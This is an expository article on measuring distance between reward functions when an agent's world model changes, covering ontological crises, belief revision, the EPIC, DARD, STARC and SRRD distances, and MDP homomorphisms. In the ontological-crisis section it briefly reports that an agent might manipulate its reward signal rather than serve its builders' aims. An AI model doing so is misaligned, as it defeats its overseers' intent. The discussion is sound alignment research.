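# Comparing reward functions across different state spaces with homomorphisms, state abstractions and bisimulation metrics

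## When the states a reward was defined on are replaced

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, a reward function expresses an agent's goal by assigning a score to each state of the world, or to each step from one state to the next. The agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. The states are part of the agent's world model, which represents its environment with states, actions and transition probabilities. If the agent finds that this model is false or too coarse, it may have to replace it, and the new model may contain none of the states on which the reward function was defined. The agent then needs a new reward function, ideally the one that changes its values least.

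That requires a distance between reward functions on different sets of states, but the established distances only compare rewards on the same set. Three bodies of theory relate one set of states to another, and each might provide such a distance. An MDP homomorphism maps one model onto another while preserving rewards and transition probabilities. A state abstraction groups states into blocks and treats each block as one state. A bisimulation metric measures the distance between states using differences in immediate reward and in where actions lead.

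### Rewards, policies and preferences

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An MDP is therefore a world model with a goal attached. A very small one has two rooms, x and y, and two actions, stay and switch:

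| Room | stay leads to | switch leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | y | 1 |
| y | y | x | 0 |

Each time the agent acts, it receives the reward of the room it is in. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Swapping the names x and y leaves the transitions in the two columns unchanged, so the rooms differ only in their rewards.

A policy is a rule, such as "always stay", that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Its expected discounted reward, written J, is the average of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … over possible courses of events, where Rₜ is the reward at step t. An agent that starts in x and always stays earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One that starts in x and always switches earns a reward only every other step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted reward from each state. For "always stay", it is 10 at x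 and 0 at y.

The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J. For an agent that starts in x, "always stay" ranks above "always switch". A reward of 2 in x and 0 in y doubles every total and keeps the same ranking, but a reward of 0 in x and 1 in y reverses it. Two rewards with the same ordering represent the same preferences in that model, even if their values differ.

A pseudometric is a distance that is zero from any object to itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from a to c is never more than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Unlike an ordinary metric, it can be zero between distinct objects. For example, the difference between two people's birth years is zero if they were born in the same year. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, argue that a pseudometric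 is usually the right kind of distance for rewards, because two rewards can differ in their numbers and still be equivalent as goals.

### The ontological crisis

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its new model lacks the states its goal was defined on. ("Ontology" here means the agent's model of its environment.) De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so a programmer can write the goal as a function of what the atoms are doing. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. The old function takes atoms as its input, so the agent cannot score any state in the new model until the goal is translated.

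Leaving the goal untranslated can misdirect the agent. The article *ontology identification* imagines an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent considers only hypotheses in which classical atoms are fundamental, and then receives evidence for quantum physics, the simplest hypothesis still open to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent would then act to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. The article notes that the agent would behave the same way if it could believe in quantum universes but gave them all the same score.

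De Blanc considers avoiding the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same whenever the agent's model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, has a goal of this kind. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to do what the builders want.

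An agent would face this problem even without a revolution in physics if it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and *ontology identification* expects this to happen much earlier than any physical discovery. The new model does not have to predict anything new. *Natural Latents* (2025) starts from two Bayesian agents (agents that hold probabilities and update them on evidence) that have each learned a model of the same environment. The two may agree on every observable and still use different latent variables, the unobserved quantities inside a model. A goal stated in terms of one agent's latent variables has no ready meaning in terms of the other's.

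De Blanc also gives a case small enough to write out in full. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells:

| Model | Cell | left leads to | right leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Old | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
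| Old | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Old | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| New | A | A | B | ? |
| New | B | A | C | ? |
| New | C | B | D | ? |
| New | D | C | E | ? |
| New | E | D | E | ? |

The MDP's discount factor is 0.9. In de Blanc's version, the agent can also see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. His translation method matches the cells of the two corridors by their transitions and by what the agent sees there. Any five numbers in the last column would be a legitimate reward function. De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should stand at the right end of the new corridor. Less plausibly, it might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected. He finds every other answer counterintuitive. Few would disagree, but they can rely on intuition here because everyone knows what a corridor is. Intuition would help much less with the move from atoms to quantum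 fields.

### Changing as little as possible

Since the 1980s, logicians have studied the related problem of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, a belief state is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. To revise it by a new sentence, the agent adds the sentence and removes whatever it must to stay consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the guiding idea for removing beliefs is that the agent should give them up only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

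A rule that values should change as little as possible when the model must change would be incomplete, because the same rule is incomplete even for beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the belief about the party, together with the belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. The same conclusions follow from both sets of beliefs. Abe and Bob then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Each gives up just one of his basic beliefs, but Abe still thinks that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, while Bob now thinks that she won't.

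A theorem in Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* shows how general the difficulty is. If an agent could adopt either of two distinct belief sets in response to news that contradicts its present beliefs, the sentences on which one departs from the old set never include all the sentences on which the other does. Every candidate is therefore a minimal change when judged by inclusion alone, so the instruction to change minimally permits all of them.

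Choosing among the candidates requires an added ranking. One option is to rank beliefs by how "entrenched" they are, so that the agent gives up a stray fact before a law of nature. Another is to rank possible worlds by closeness. Adam Grove pictured the worlds that fit the old beliefs at the centre of a system of spheres, with revision moving to the nearest worlds in which the new information is true. *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* (Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta, 1999) derives closeness from a distance between individual worlds, and the choice of distance can decide which beliefs the agent keeps. Suppose an agent believes that the lamp works, the window is shut and the door is locked, and then learns that the lamp is broken. Four complete descriptions of the situation fit this information, one for each combination of window and door. M. Dalal's distance counts the basic statements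 on which two descriptions differ. By that count, the nearest description differs from the old one only about the lamp, so the agent keeps its other two beliefs. The paper also mentions a trivial distance, which is 0 between identical descriptions and 1 between any others. By that distance, all four descriptions are equally near, so the agent loses its beliefs about the window and the door.

An ordering is enough to pick the nearest candidate, and for their purposes Lehmann and colleagues require neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality. A numerical distance is needed to say how large a change was or to add up several changes. Rott goes further and denies that AGM theories rest on minimal change at all. He shows that their standard constructions sometimes discard the more entrenched of two conflicting beliefs and keep the less entrenched one. Whether or not he is right about what AGM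 theorists have been doing, his theorem shows that the instruction to change as little as possible has no content on its own.

Others have since applied the approach to preferences. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, treat a set of preferences as a kind of theory and define AGM-style removal and revision for it. Haret and Wallner change a prior preference over a set of alternatives only as much as needed to accommodate input from an authoritative source. In their setting the agent still ranks the same alternatives after the change. In an ontological crisis the alternatives themselves are gone, so a distance between two rankings of the same items can't be applied.

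### What a measure of value change should satisfy

When a reward on new states replaces a reward on the old ones, a principled measure of how much the agent's values have changed should meet five requirements.

1. It is zero exactly when the preferences agree. Subtracting the numbers will not do. Measured by straight-line (L2) distance, the two-room rewards (1, 0) and (1000, 0) are 999 apart although they order all policies alike, while (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are 0.002 apart and order them oppositely. Skalse and colleagues make the same point for reward functions generally. Across two models even the word "agree" needs work, because a policy for four cells is not a policy for five.

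2. It ignores the names of states. Nothing about the agent's values depends on whether a room bears the name x or y. De Blanc imposes a matching condition on translations between models: they should depend on the structure of the two models, and the labels of the states are irrelevant.

3. It obeys the triangle inequality across three successive models. An agent may replace its model more than once, and the change from the first model to the third should be no greater than the sum of the two changes on the way. Otherwise two revisions that each look harmless could add up to a change of any size. The inequality also saves work, as Gleave and colleagues note for rewards on one set of states: if a cheap stand-in is known to lie close to an expensive true reward, a comparison with the stand-in bounds the distance to the true one.

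4. It separates a change in values from a change in beliefs. Suppose that the corridor agent still wants only to stand at the right end. From the left end, walking right is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 in the old model and 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 in the new one. The agent's prospects have fallen because the corridor is longer, and a measure that compared expected rewards would record this as a change of heart.

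5. It needs no prior verdict on which new states are as good as which old ones.

Values are harder to separate from beliefs than the corridor example suggests. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues write in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action assume preferences change only when beliefs do, but that preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light. A new world model introduces such possibilities, so an ontological crisis is likely to bring both kinds of change at once.

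In the corridor, a prior verdict about which new cells are as good as which old ones would settle the new reward by itself. Suppose someone declares that E is as good as cell 4 and that the other new cells are as good as cells 1 to 3. The new reward is then 1 in E and 0 elsewhere. If someone else declares that D and E are both as good as cell 4, an agent that has reached the wall loses nothing by pacing between E and D, whereas under the first reward it would lose 1 unit of reward at every visit to D. If the measure takes either declaration as its standard of sameness, the corresponding reward is at distance zero from the old one. The distance then only confirms the values that the verdict had already fixed, and doesn't help to select a reward.

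Facts about how a new model relates to the old one do not by themselves settle what is as good as what. This requirement may still seem too strict, because the evidence that drives an agent to a new model often reveals such facts, and the agent should use them. An agent that finds the fifth cell by walking into it, for example, knows roughly where the cell is. In *ontology identification*, the diamond-making agent learns about neutrons and has to ask whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It knows that carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon and is heavier by two neutrons, which are all the relevant facts, but it still has to decide whether to care about the difference. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since someone could know everything about the animal's brain and abilities and still have to decide how much it matters. Rewriting an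 old category in terms of newly discovered parts can thus decide cases that nobody had considered when the category was drawn up.

The same article allows that a formal part of the problem may be separable from such rulings. One example is how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were its only isotope. A distance that met all five requirements would be one way to state that formal part precisely.

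## Measuring distance between rewards on one state space

Researchers developed distances between reward functions because engineers often train a reward function on human demonstrations or judgements instead of writing it by hand, and then want to know how far it is from the reward people had in mind. The usual test was to train a policy on the learned reward and see how well it performed. Gleave and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and passes the test. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent heads for C, which the user likes least.

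Comparing the two reward functions directly would reveal the error before anyone trained a policy. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three distances for this, called EPIC, DARD and STARC. Each converts both rewards to a standard form and compares the results entry by entry.

### Why subtraction fails

In its most general form, a reward function R(s, a, s') gives a number for taking action a in state s and landing in state s'. Subtracting one such function from another, entry by entry, can show a large difference even when both order policies the same way. One cause is scale, as in the two-room rewards (1, 0) and (1000, 0), but dividing each function's list of numbers by its overall size removes differences of scale. Another cause is potential shaping, which this division does not remove. Take any function Φ of states, called a potential, and add γΦ(s')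 − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. Along any sequence of transitions, the γΦ(s₁) added at the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) added at the second, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the policy ordering stays the same.

In the two-room example, let the potential of y be 0 and that of x be either 1 or 10:

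| Step | Original reward | Shaped with Φ(x) = 1 | Shaped with Φ(x) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, stay | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| x, switch | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| y, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y, switch | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |

The first shaped reward gives the agent reward for arriving in x instead of for being there. The rewards in all three columns rank the policies the same way, but the L2 distance between the original and the last column is √182, or about 13.5. A reward with the opposite goal, 1 in y and 0 in x, is only 2 away from the original.

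Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. As Gleave and colleagues explain, it is the only kind of addition to a reward that preserves optimal policies in every environment. Any other addition will, for some reward and some transition function, leave none of the original optimal policies optimal. Adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping with a constant potential.

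The smallest distance between two families of equivalent rewards is always zero, because multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number preserves the ordering, so every family contains rewards arbitrarily close to zero. Gleave and colleagues tested a version of this distance that divides out the scale, but it isn't symmetric in general, and one set of comparisons took 31 hours to compute. Canonicalisation instead replaces each reward with one fixed representative of its family.

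### EPIC

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. It removes shaping by correcting each reward with averages:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here E is the average over states S and S' drawn independently from one fixed distribution and an action A drawn from another. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average undoes the change. Adding the average for s' similarly undoes the increase in reward for entering s', and the last term removes any constant.

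With uniform distributions in the two-room example, all three columns of the table above have the same canonical form. It is +0.45 for every step that ends in x and −0.45 for every step that ends in y.

EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution, evaluates both canonical rewards at each transition and computes their Pearson correlation ρ, which does not depend on their scale. The distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Rewarding y instead of x flips every sign in the canonical form, so ρ is −1 and the EPIC distance between the two goals is 1.

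The EPIC distance depends on which transitions the coverage distribution includes. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a task in which a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from random behaviour, 0.00005 with transitions from an expert, which does not need to go near that state, and 0.397 with a mixture of the two. The mixture's distance was the best warning, because policies trained on Mirage averaged −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

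A distance of this kind is useful if it limits regret, the reward an agent loses, as measured by one reward function, when it follows the policy that another recommends. For an agent that should maximise R₁ but follows the best policy for R₂, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16K‖R₁‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖₂ is the L2 size of R₁, and K says how much more often the two optimal policies make any given transition than the coverage distribution includes it. The canonical form uses no transition probabilities, so the bound applies even in environments that nobody has tested. It has no counterpart in the other direction. If an environment moved the agent to a random state whatever it did, every policy would earn the same and the regret would be zero, however different the rewards were. No distance that ignores transitions can therefore guarantee that distant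 rewards lead to high regret.

### DARD

EPIC's averages cover all pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. This is harmless when the reward is a known formula, but a learned reward may give meaningless values for transitions unlike any in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for that transition is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC would include it in its averages.

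The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) of Wulfe and colleagues keeps the structure of EPIC's formula but draws the next states from a model of the environment's transitions. The average for s then covers only states the agent could reach from s, and the average for s' only those it could reach from s'. The final term still pairs successors of s with successors of s', so it may include some impossible moves, though these are usually less extreme than teleporting. In the two-room example, DARD gives the same ±0.45 as EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues compared learned rewards in two physical simulations, one of multi-agent navigation and one of a robotic arm, and found that DARD predicted the performance of the resulting policies much better than EPIC did.

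Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD's standard form doesn't generally differ from the original reward by potential shaping alone, and that applying the formula twice may give a different result from applying it once. They also show that impossible moves can affect the distance. In their example, three states form a ring, and every action moves the agent one place round it. Two rewards are zero for these moves and differ only for moves that can't happen. Every policy earns zero under both rewards, so the rewards rank policies identically, but the DARD distance between them is greater than zero.

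### STARC

Designing a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies the same way requires knowing every change to a reward that preserves the ordering. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that two rewards order all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the expected reward of each action the same. For example, if a coin toss decides where an action leads, it can add 1 to the reward for heads and subtract 1 from the reward for tails. It can also change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount.

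STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues built on this theorem. Each member works in three steps:

1. Canonicalise. A linear function c replaces each reward with a representative that is the same for all rewards related by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Normalise. Dividing c(R) by its size removes the scale. If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays zero.
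3. Measure. An ordinary distance, such as L2, compares the two results.

The simplest canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. It fixes any policy π, computes that policy's value function V under the reward in question, and sets

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where E now averages over the next states S' that action a can produce in s. This quantity is known in reinforcement learning as the advantage function. It measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

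In the two-room example, let π choose between stay and switch at random, and let the reward be 1 in x. The agent is then equally likely to be in either room after each step, so V(x) = 1 + 0.9 × ½(V(x) + V(y)) and V(y) = 0.9 × ½(V(x) + V(y)). The solution is V(x) = 5.5 and V(y) = 4.5. Staying in x has an advantage of 1 − 5.5 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 0.45, and the other entries follow in the same way:

| Step | c(R) if x pays 1 | c(R) if y pays 1 | Normalised, x pays 1 | Normalised, y pays 1 |
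|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, stay | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| x, switch | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| y, stay | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| y, switch | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Each column of canonical rewards has L2 size 0.9, so normalising turns every 0.45 into 0.5. The two normalised columns then differ by 1 in all four entries, so the distance between them is √4 = 2. This is the largest possible distance between two columns of size 1, so the two goals are as opposed as they can be.

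Other goals fall in between. A reward of 1 for every switch, in either room, has a canonical form of +0.5 for switching and −0.5 for staying. Its distance from the reward for being in x is √2 (about 1.41), the distance between perpendicular unit vectors. A constant reward has a canonical form of zero and is at distance 1 from every other goal.

Skalse and colleagues prove three main results for environments with finitely many states and actions. Every STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies alike, which was the first requirement for a measure of value change. Every STARC distance also limits regret from above. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

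J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where J₁ is a policy's expected discounted reward under R₁, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. Finally, there is a lower bound of the same form. Some pair of policies that satisfies the same condition has a regret of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), with another positive constant L. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret.

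The two opposite goals in the two-room example illustrate the bounds. Under the reward for x, an agent that starts in x and stays there earns 10. If it moves to y and stays there, it earns only 1, for its first step. An agent that optimises the reward for y will move to y, so it loses 9 units under the reward for x, the full difference between the best and worst policies.

The bounds measure loss relative to this difference, max J₁ − min J₁. EPIC's bound instead uses the size of the reward's numbers, which Skalse and colleagues argue can make a serious loss look small. If a reward contains large numbers but all policies earn nearly the same total, an agent could lose almost all of max J₁ − min J₁, and the loss would still be small relative to those numbers. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC provides neither of the two bounds when regret is measured relative to max J₁ − min J₁.

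STARC distances track regret for a geometric reason. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy makes each transition, with less weight on later steps. Multiplying each entry by that transition's reward and adding up the results gives J. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space of these lists, and the policy ordering ranks policies by how far they lie in that direction. Up to constant factors, every STARC distance equals the angle between two such directions after removing the components that make no difference to any policy.

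Any two pseudometrics with both regret bounds must also agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their answer to how to measure the distance between rewards is essentially complete. But the constant factors still matter when choosing the smallest change in an agent's values. One distance might place two candidate rewards at 0.2 and 0.3 from the old reward, while another that never differs from it by more than a factor of two places them at 0.4 and 0.3. Both distances could satisfy the theorems, but minimizing them would select different rewards.

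### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances experimentally. They generated random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in them. For each pair, they computed each distance and the regret between the two optimal policies. With L2 used for both normalising and measuring, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL.

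The choice of norm, the rule for measuring a list's size, also mattered. VAL did better with L1, which adds up absolute values, and reached a correlation of 0.873. Pairing EPIC's canonical form with versions of the L∞ norm, which uses only the largest absolute value, reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. VAL still beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and distance tested. The test environments were small and artificial, and the authors describe their evidence on which STARC distance works best in practice as indicative.

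In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distances from samples, which makes the results harder to interpret. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance in Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target. Their estimates of the distance from the true reward were 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, where the exact distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, where the exact distance is 2. Two other rewards fell between these in the expected order, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly even though noise made the smallest distance too large and the largest too small.

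Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to VAL for a different reason. It needs a value function, and computing one can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. They therefore start from EPIC and DARD and address their shared sensitivity to missing transitions. A dataset usually covers only a few of the possible transitions. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid that moves one square at a time makes fewer than 400 distinct transitions, while the full set of combinations has at least 10,000. EPIC's sample estimates divide by the number of transitions that should be present, so missing ones distort the averages. In a simulation with eight states, shaped versions of the same reward should all have received the same canonical value, and they did when the data were complete. With about a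 third of the transitions missing, the values had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

Their remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes its averages over transitions that the data are more likely to contain:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

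S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s' and s respectively, S₃ are the starting states of all sampled transitions, and S₄ are the states that follow S₃. The first three averages resemble those in EPIC and DARD. They remove the potentials of s and s' but leave the potentials of S₁ to S₄, which the other four averages cancel. The transitions in those four averages end only in S₅ (the states that follow S₁) or S₆ (the states that follow S₂), so the potentials of S₅ and S₆ also cancel. SRRD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

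Suppose two rewards differ only by shaping, M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the shaping left after canonicalization, relative to the largest value the canonical reward could take, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These worst-case bounds assume that the data include nearly all the transitions the environment's dynamics allow.

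The experiments mostly favour SRRD too. On 20 × 20 grids, the authors sampled transitions from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with less data than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could only move to adjacent squares, the data covered less than 10% of the combinations, and EPIC did hardly better than comparing the rewards without canonicalisation. The authors also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a given reward function. Across seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, and four types of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24.

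### What the two rewards must share

SRRD handles missing transitions, but it still compares two rewards only at transitions that both samples contain. The old and new corridors share no transitions. The old one has four cells and two actions, so its canonical reward has eight entries, one for each cell and action. The new one has ten. STARC's first two steps still work, because they canonicalise and normalise each reward within its own corridor. The subtraction then fails because it requires matching entries, and the formula doesn't specify whether a step right from cell 3 matches a step right from C or from D.

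The coverage distribution in EPIC, DARD and SRRD has the same problem. The new reward is undefined on the step from cell 3 to cell 4, and the old reward is undefined on the step from D to E, so the distribution can't include either step. The two rewards must also share a transition function. DARD uses one transition model to canonicalise both rewards, and STARC's theorems compare the returns of the same policies under two rewards, but no policy is defined on both corridors.

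A pullback would give each new state an old reward to compare against, by mapping the state to an old one and using the reward there. Bisimulation metrics pair states more loosely, by measuring the distance between them.

### When only the transitions change

An agent may also discover that its states were right but its transition probabilities were wrong. Every entry in the old reward function then corresponds to one in the new, so we might expect the old reward to carry over easily.

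Suppose an agent in state s can pass or gamble. Passing leads to w and gives a reward of 0.5. Gambling leads to u or v with probability ½ each. From u, v or w, every action returns to s and gives a reward of 0. Reward R₁ gives +1 for a gamble that ends in u and −1 for one that ends in v, while R₂ gives 0 for both. Gambling has an expected reward of 0 under both R₁ and R₂, so both rank passing above gambling. They order all policies the same way, and the STARC distance between them is 0.

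The agent then learns that the gamble leads to u with probability 0.9 and to v with probability 0.1. Under R₁, the gamble is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, which is better than passing. Under R₂, it is still worth 0. The two rewards now order the policies in opposite ways, and the L2 STARC distance between them has gone from 0 to 2. If the agent's values consist of its old preferences, both rewards express them perfectly, and those preferences don't determine which reward the agent should carry forward.

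Under the new odds, the gamble could have any value L. If the reward is 1.25L for u and −1.25L for v, the gamble is worth L under the new odds, but the two amounts cancel at even odds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) proves this in general. For any old reward, we can choose any expected values for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed. Some reward then has the same expected values as the old one under the old transitions and the chosen values under the new ones.

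The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, S'-redistribution can't change it. But restricting rewards to this form doesn't remove the problem. In the example, a reward of +1 for being in u and −1 for being in v would also make taking the gamble no better or worse than not taking it at even odds, but better at the new odds.

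The agent doesn't have to choose a reward function, because it already has one written down, such as R₁, and can keep it. This works as a rule, but whether the agent gambles under the new odds then depends on numbers that never affected its preferences before. If the rewards had been written as 0 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the agent would have ranked its policies in exactly the same way under the old odds.

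In their paper on STARC, Skalse and colleagues argue that the dependence on transitions isn't a meaningful limitation, because anyone who wants to evaluate a reward in a different environment can use that environment's transition function. This is adequate for the task they had in mind, in which both reward functions are given and the question is how much harm would come from using one in place of the other. With the new odds, the STARC distance correctly shows that R₁ and R₂ are opposed. But an agent that has changed its model also needs to know which of them represents its old values, and the new transition function gives no information about that.

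EPIC, by contrast, assigns a nonzero distance to R₁ and R₂ even when the odds are equal, provided the coverage distribution includes every transition, because scaling and shaping can't turn R₁ into R₂. Gleave and colleagues regard this as a strength. They describe two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 whether or not the agent slips. But this means EPIC can report a difference in values between rewards that express identical preferences in the agent's current model, which the first requirement rules out.

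More evidence about the agent's preferences would also help. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Cao and colleagues showed that data from several environments can narrow down which reward an agent has. In the example, the gamble's expected value at even odds gives one equation for the two unknown rewards, and its expected value at odds of 0.9 to 0.1 gives a second, so together they determine both rewards. An agent that has only ever ranked policies in the model it believed has just the first equation.

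## MDP homomorphisms: translating a reward along a structure-preserving map

A map used to translate a reward from the old corridor to the new one has to be consistent with how the agent can move in each. If it matched each new cell to a random old cell, the resulting reward function would have little to do with the agent's old goal.

In the early 2000s, Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto worked out which maps preserve the structure of a decision problem, with the aim of solving large MDPs by solving smaller ones. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, trace the idea to earlier work by Ward Whitt. An agent whose new model is more detailed than its old one can use the same maps to carry its reward from the old model to the new one.

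### What a homomorphism preserves

Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP homomorphism h as a map from a detailed MDP onto a simpler one, its image. It has two parts. A function f sends each detailed state s to a state f(s) of the image. For each s, a function gₛ sends the actions available in s to actions available in f(s). Both functions must be onto, so they leave out no state or action of the image. With a bar marking the image's transition probabilities and expected rewards, the two conditions are:

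P̄(f(s), gₛ(a), u) = the sum of P(s, a, s') over all s' with f(s') = u

R̄(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

The first condition concerns groups of states. It allows the detailed model to say more about where an action leads, as long as the total probability of landing in each group matches the image. Suppose the agent in the two-room example discovers that x is really two rooms, x₁ and x₂:

| New room | stay leads to | switch leads to | Maps to |
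|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | y | x |
| x₂ | x₂ | y | x |
| y | y | x₁ or x₂, probability ½ each | y |

Switching out of y leads to x₁ or x₂ with probability 1/2 each, so it reaches the group {x₁, x₂} with probability 1, as the old model requires.

The action maps let a homomorphism merge states that differ only in which action does what. Ravindran gives a four-state MDP in which action a₁ in state s₂ earns 0.8 and leads to s₄ with probability 0.8 and to s₁ otherwise, while action a₂ earns 0.2 and leads to s₄ with probability 0.2. In s₃ the two actions are swapped. A homomorphism can merge s₂ and s₃ by mapping a₁ in s₂ and a₂ in s₃ to the same action of the image, whereas a method that required each action to do the same thing in both states could not merge them.

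A state s and its image f(s) have the same optimal value, as Ravindran proves by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the optimal value is the largest immediate reward, which is the same in s and f(s). Suppose the values agree with m steps left. With m + 1 steps left, an action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. States with the same image have the same value with m steps left, so this expectation depends only on the total probability of reaching each group of states that share an image. The first condition makes that probability equal in both models. The values therefore agree at every finite horizon, and also in the infinite-horizon limit.

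A policy for the image gives a policy for the detailed MDP, which Ravindran calls the lifted policy. In state s, the agent looks up the action the image policy takes in f(s) and takes an action that maps to it. If two actions map to it, each gets half of that action's probability. Lifting an optimal policy of the image gives an optimal policy of the detailed MDP.

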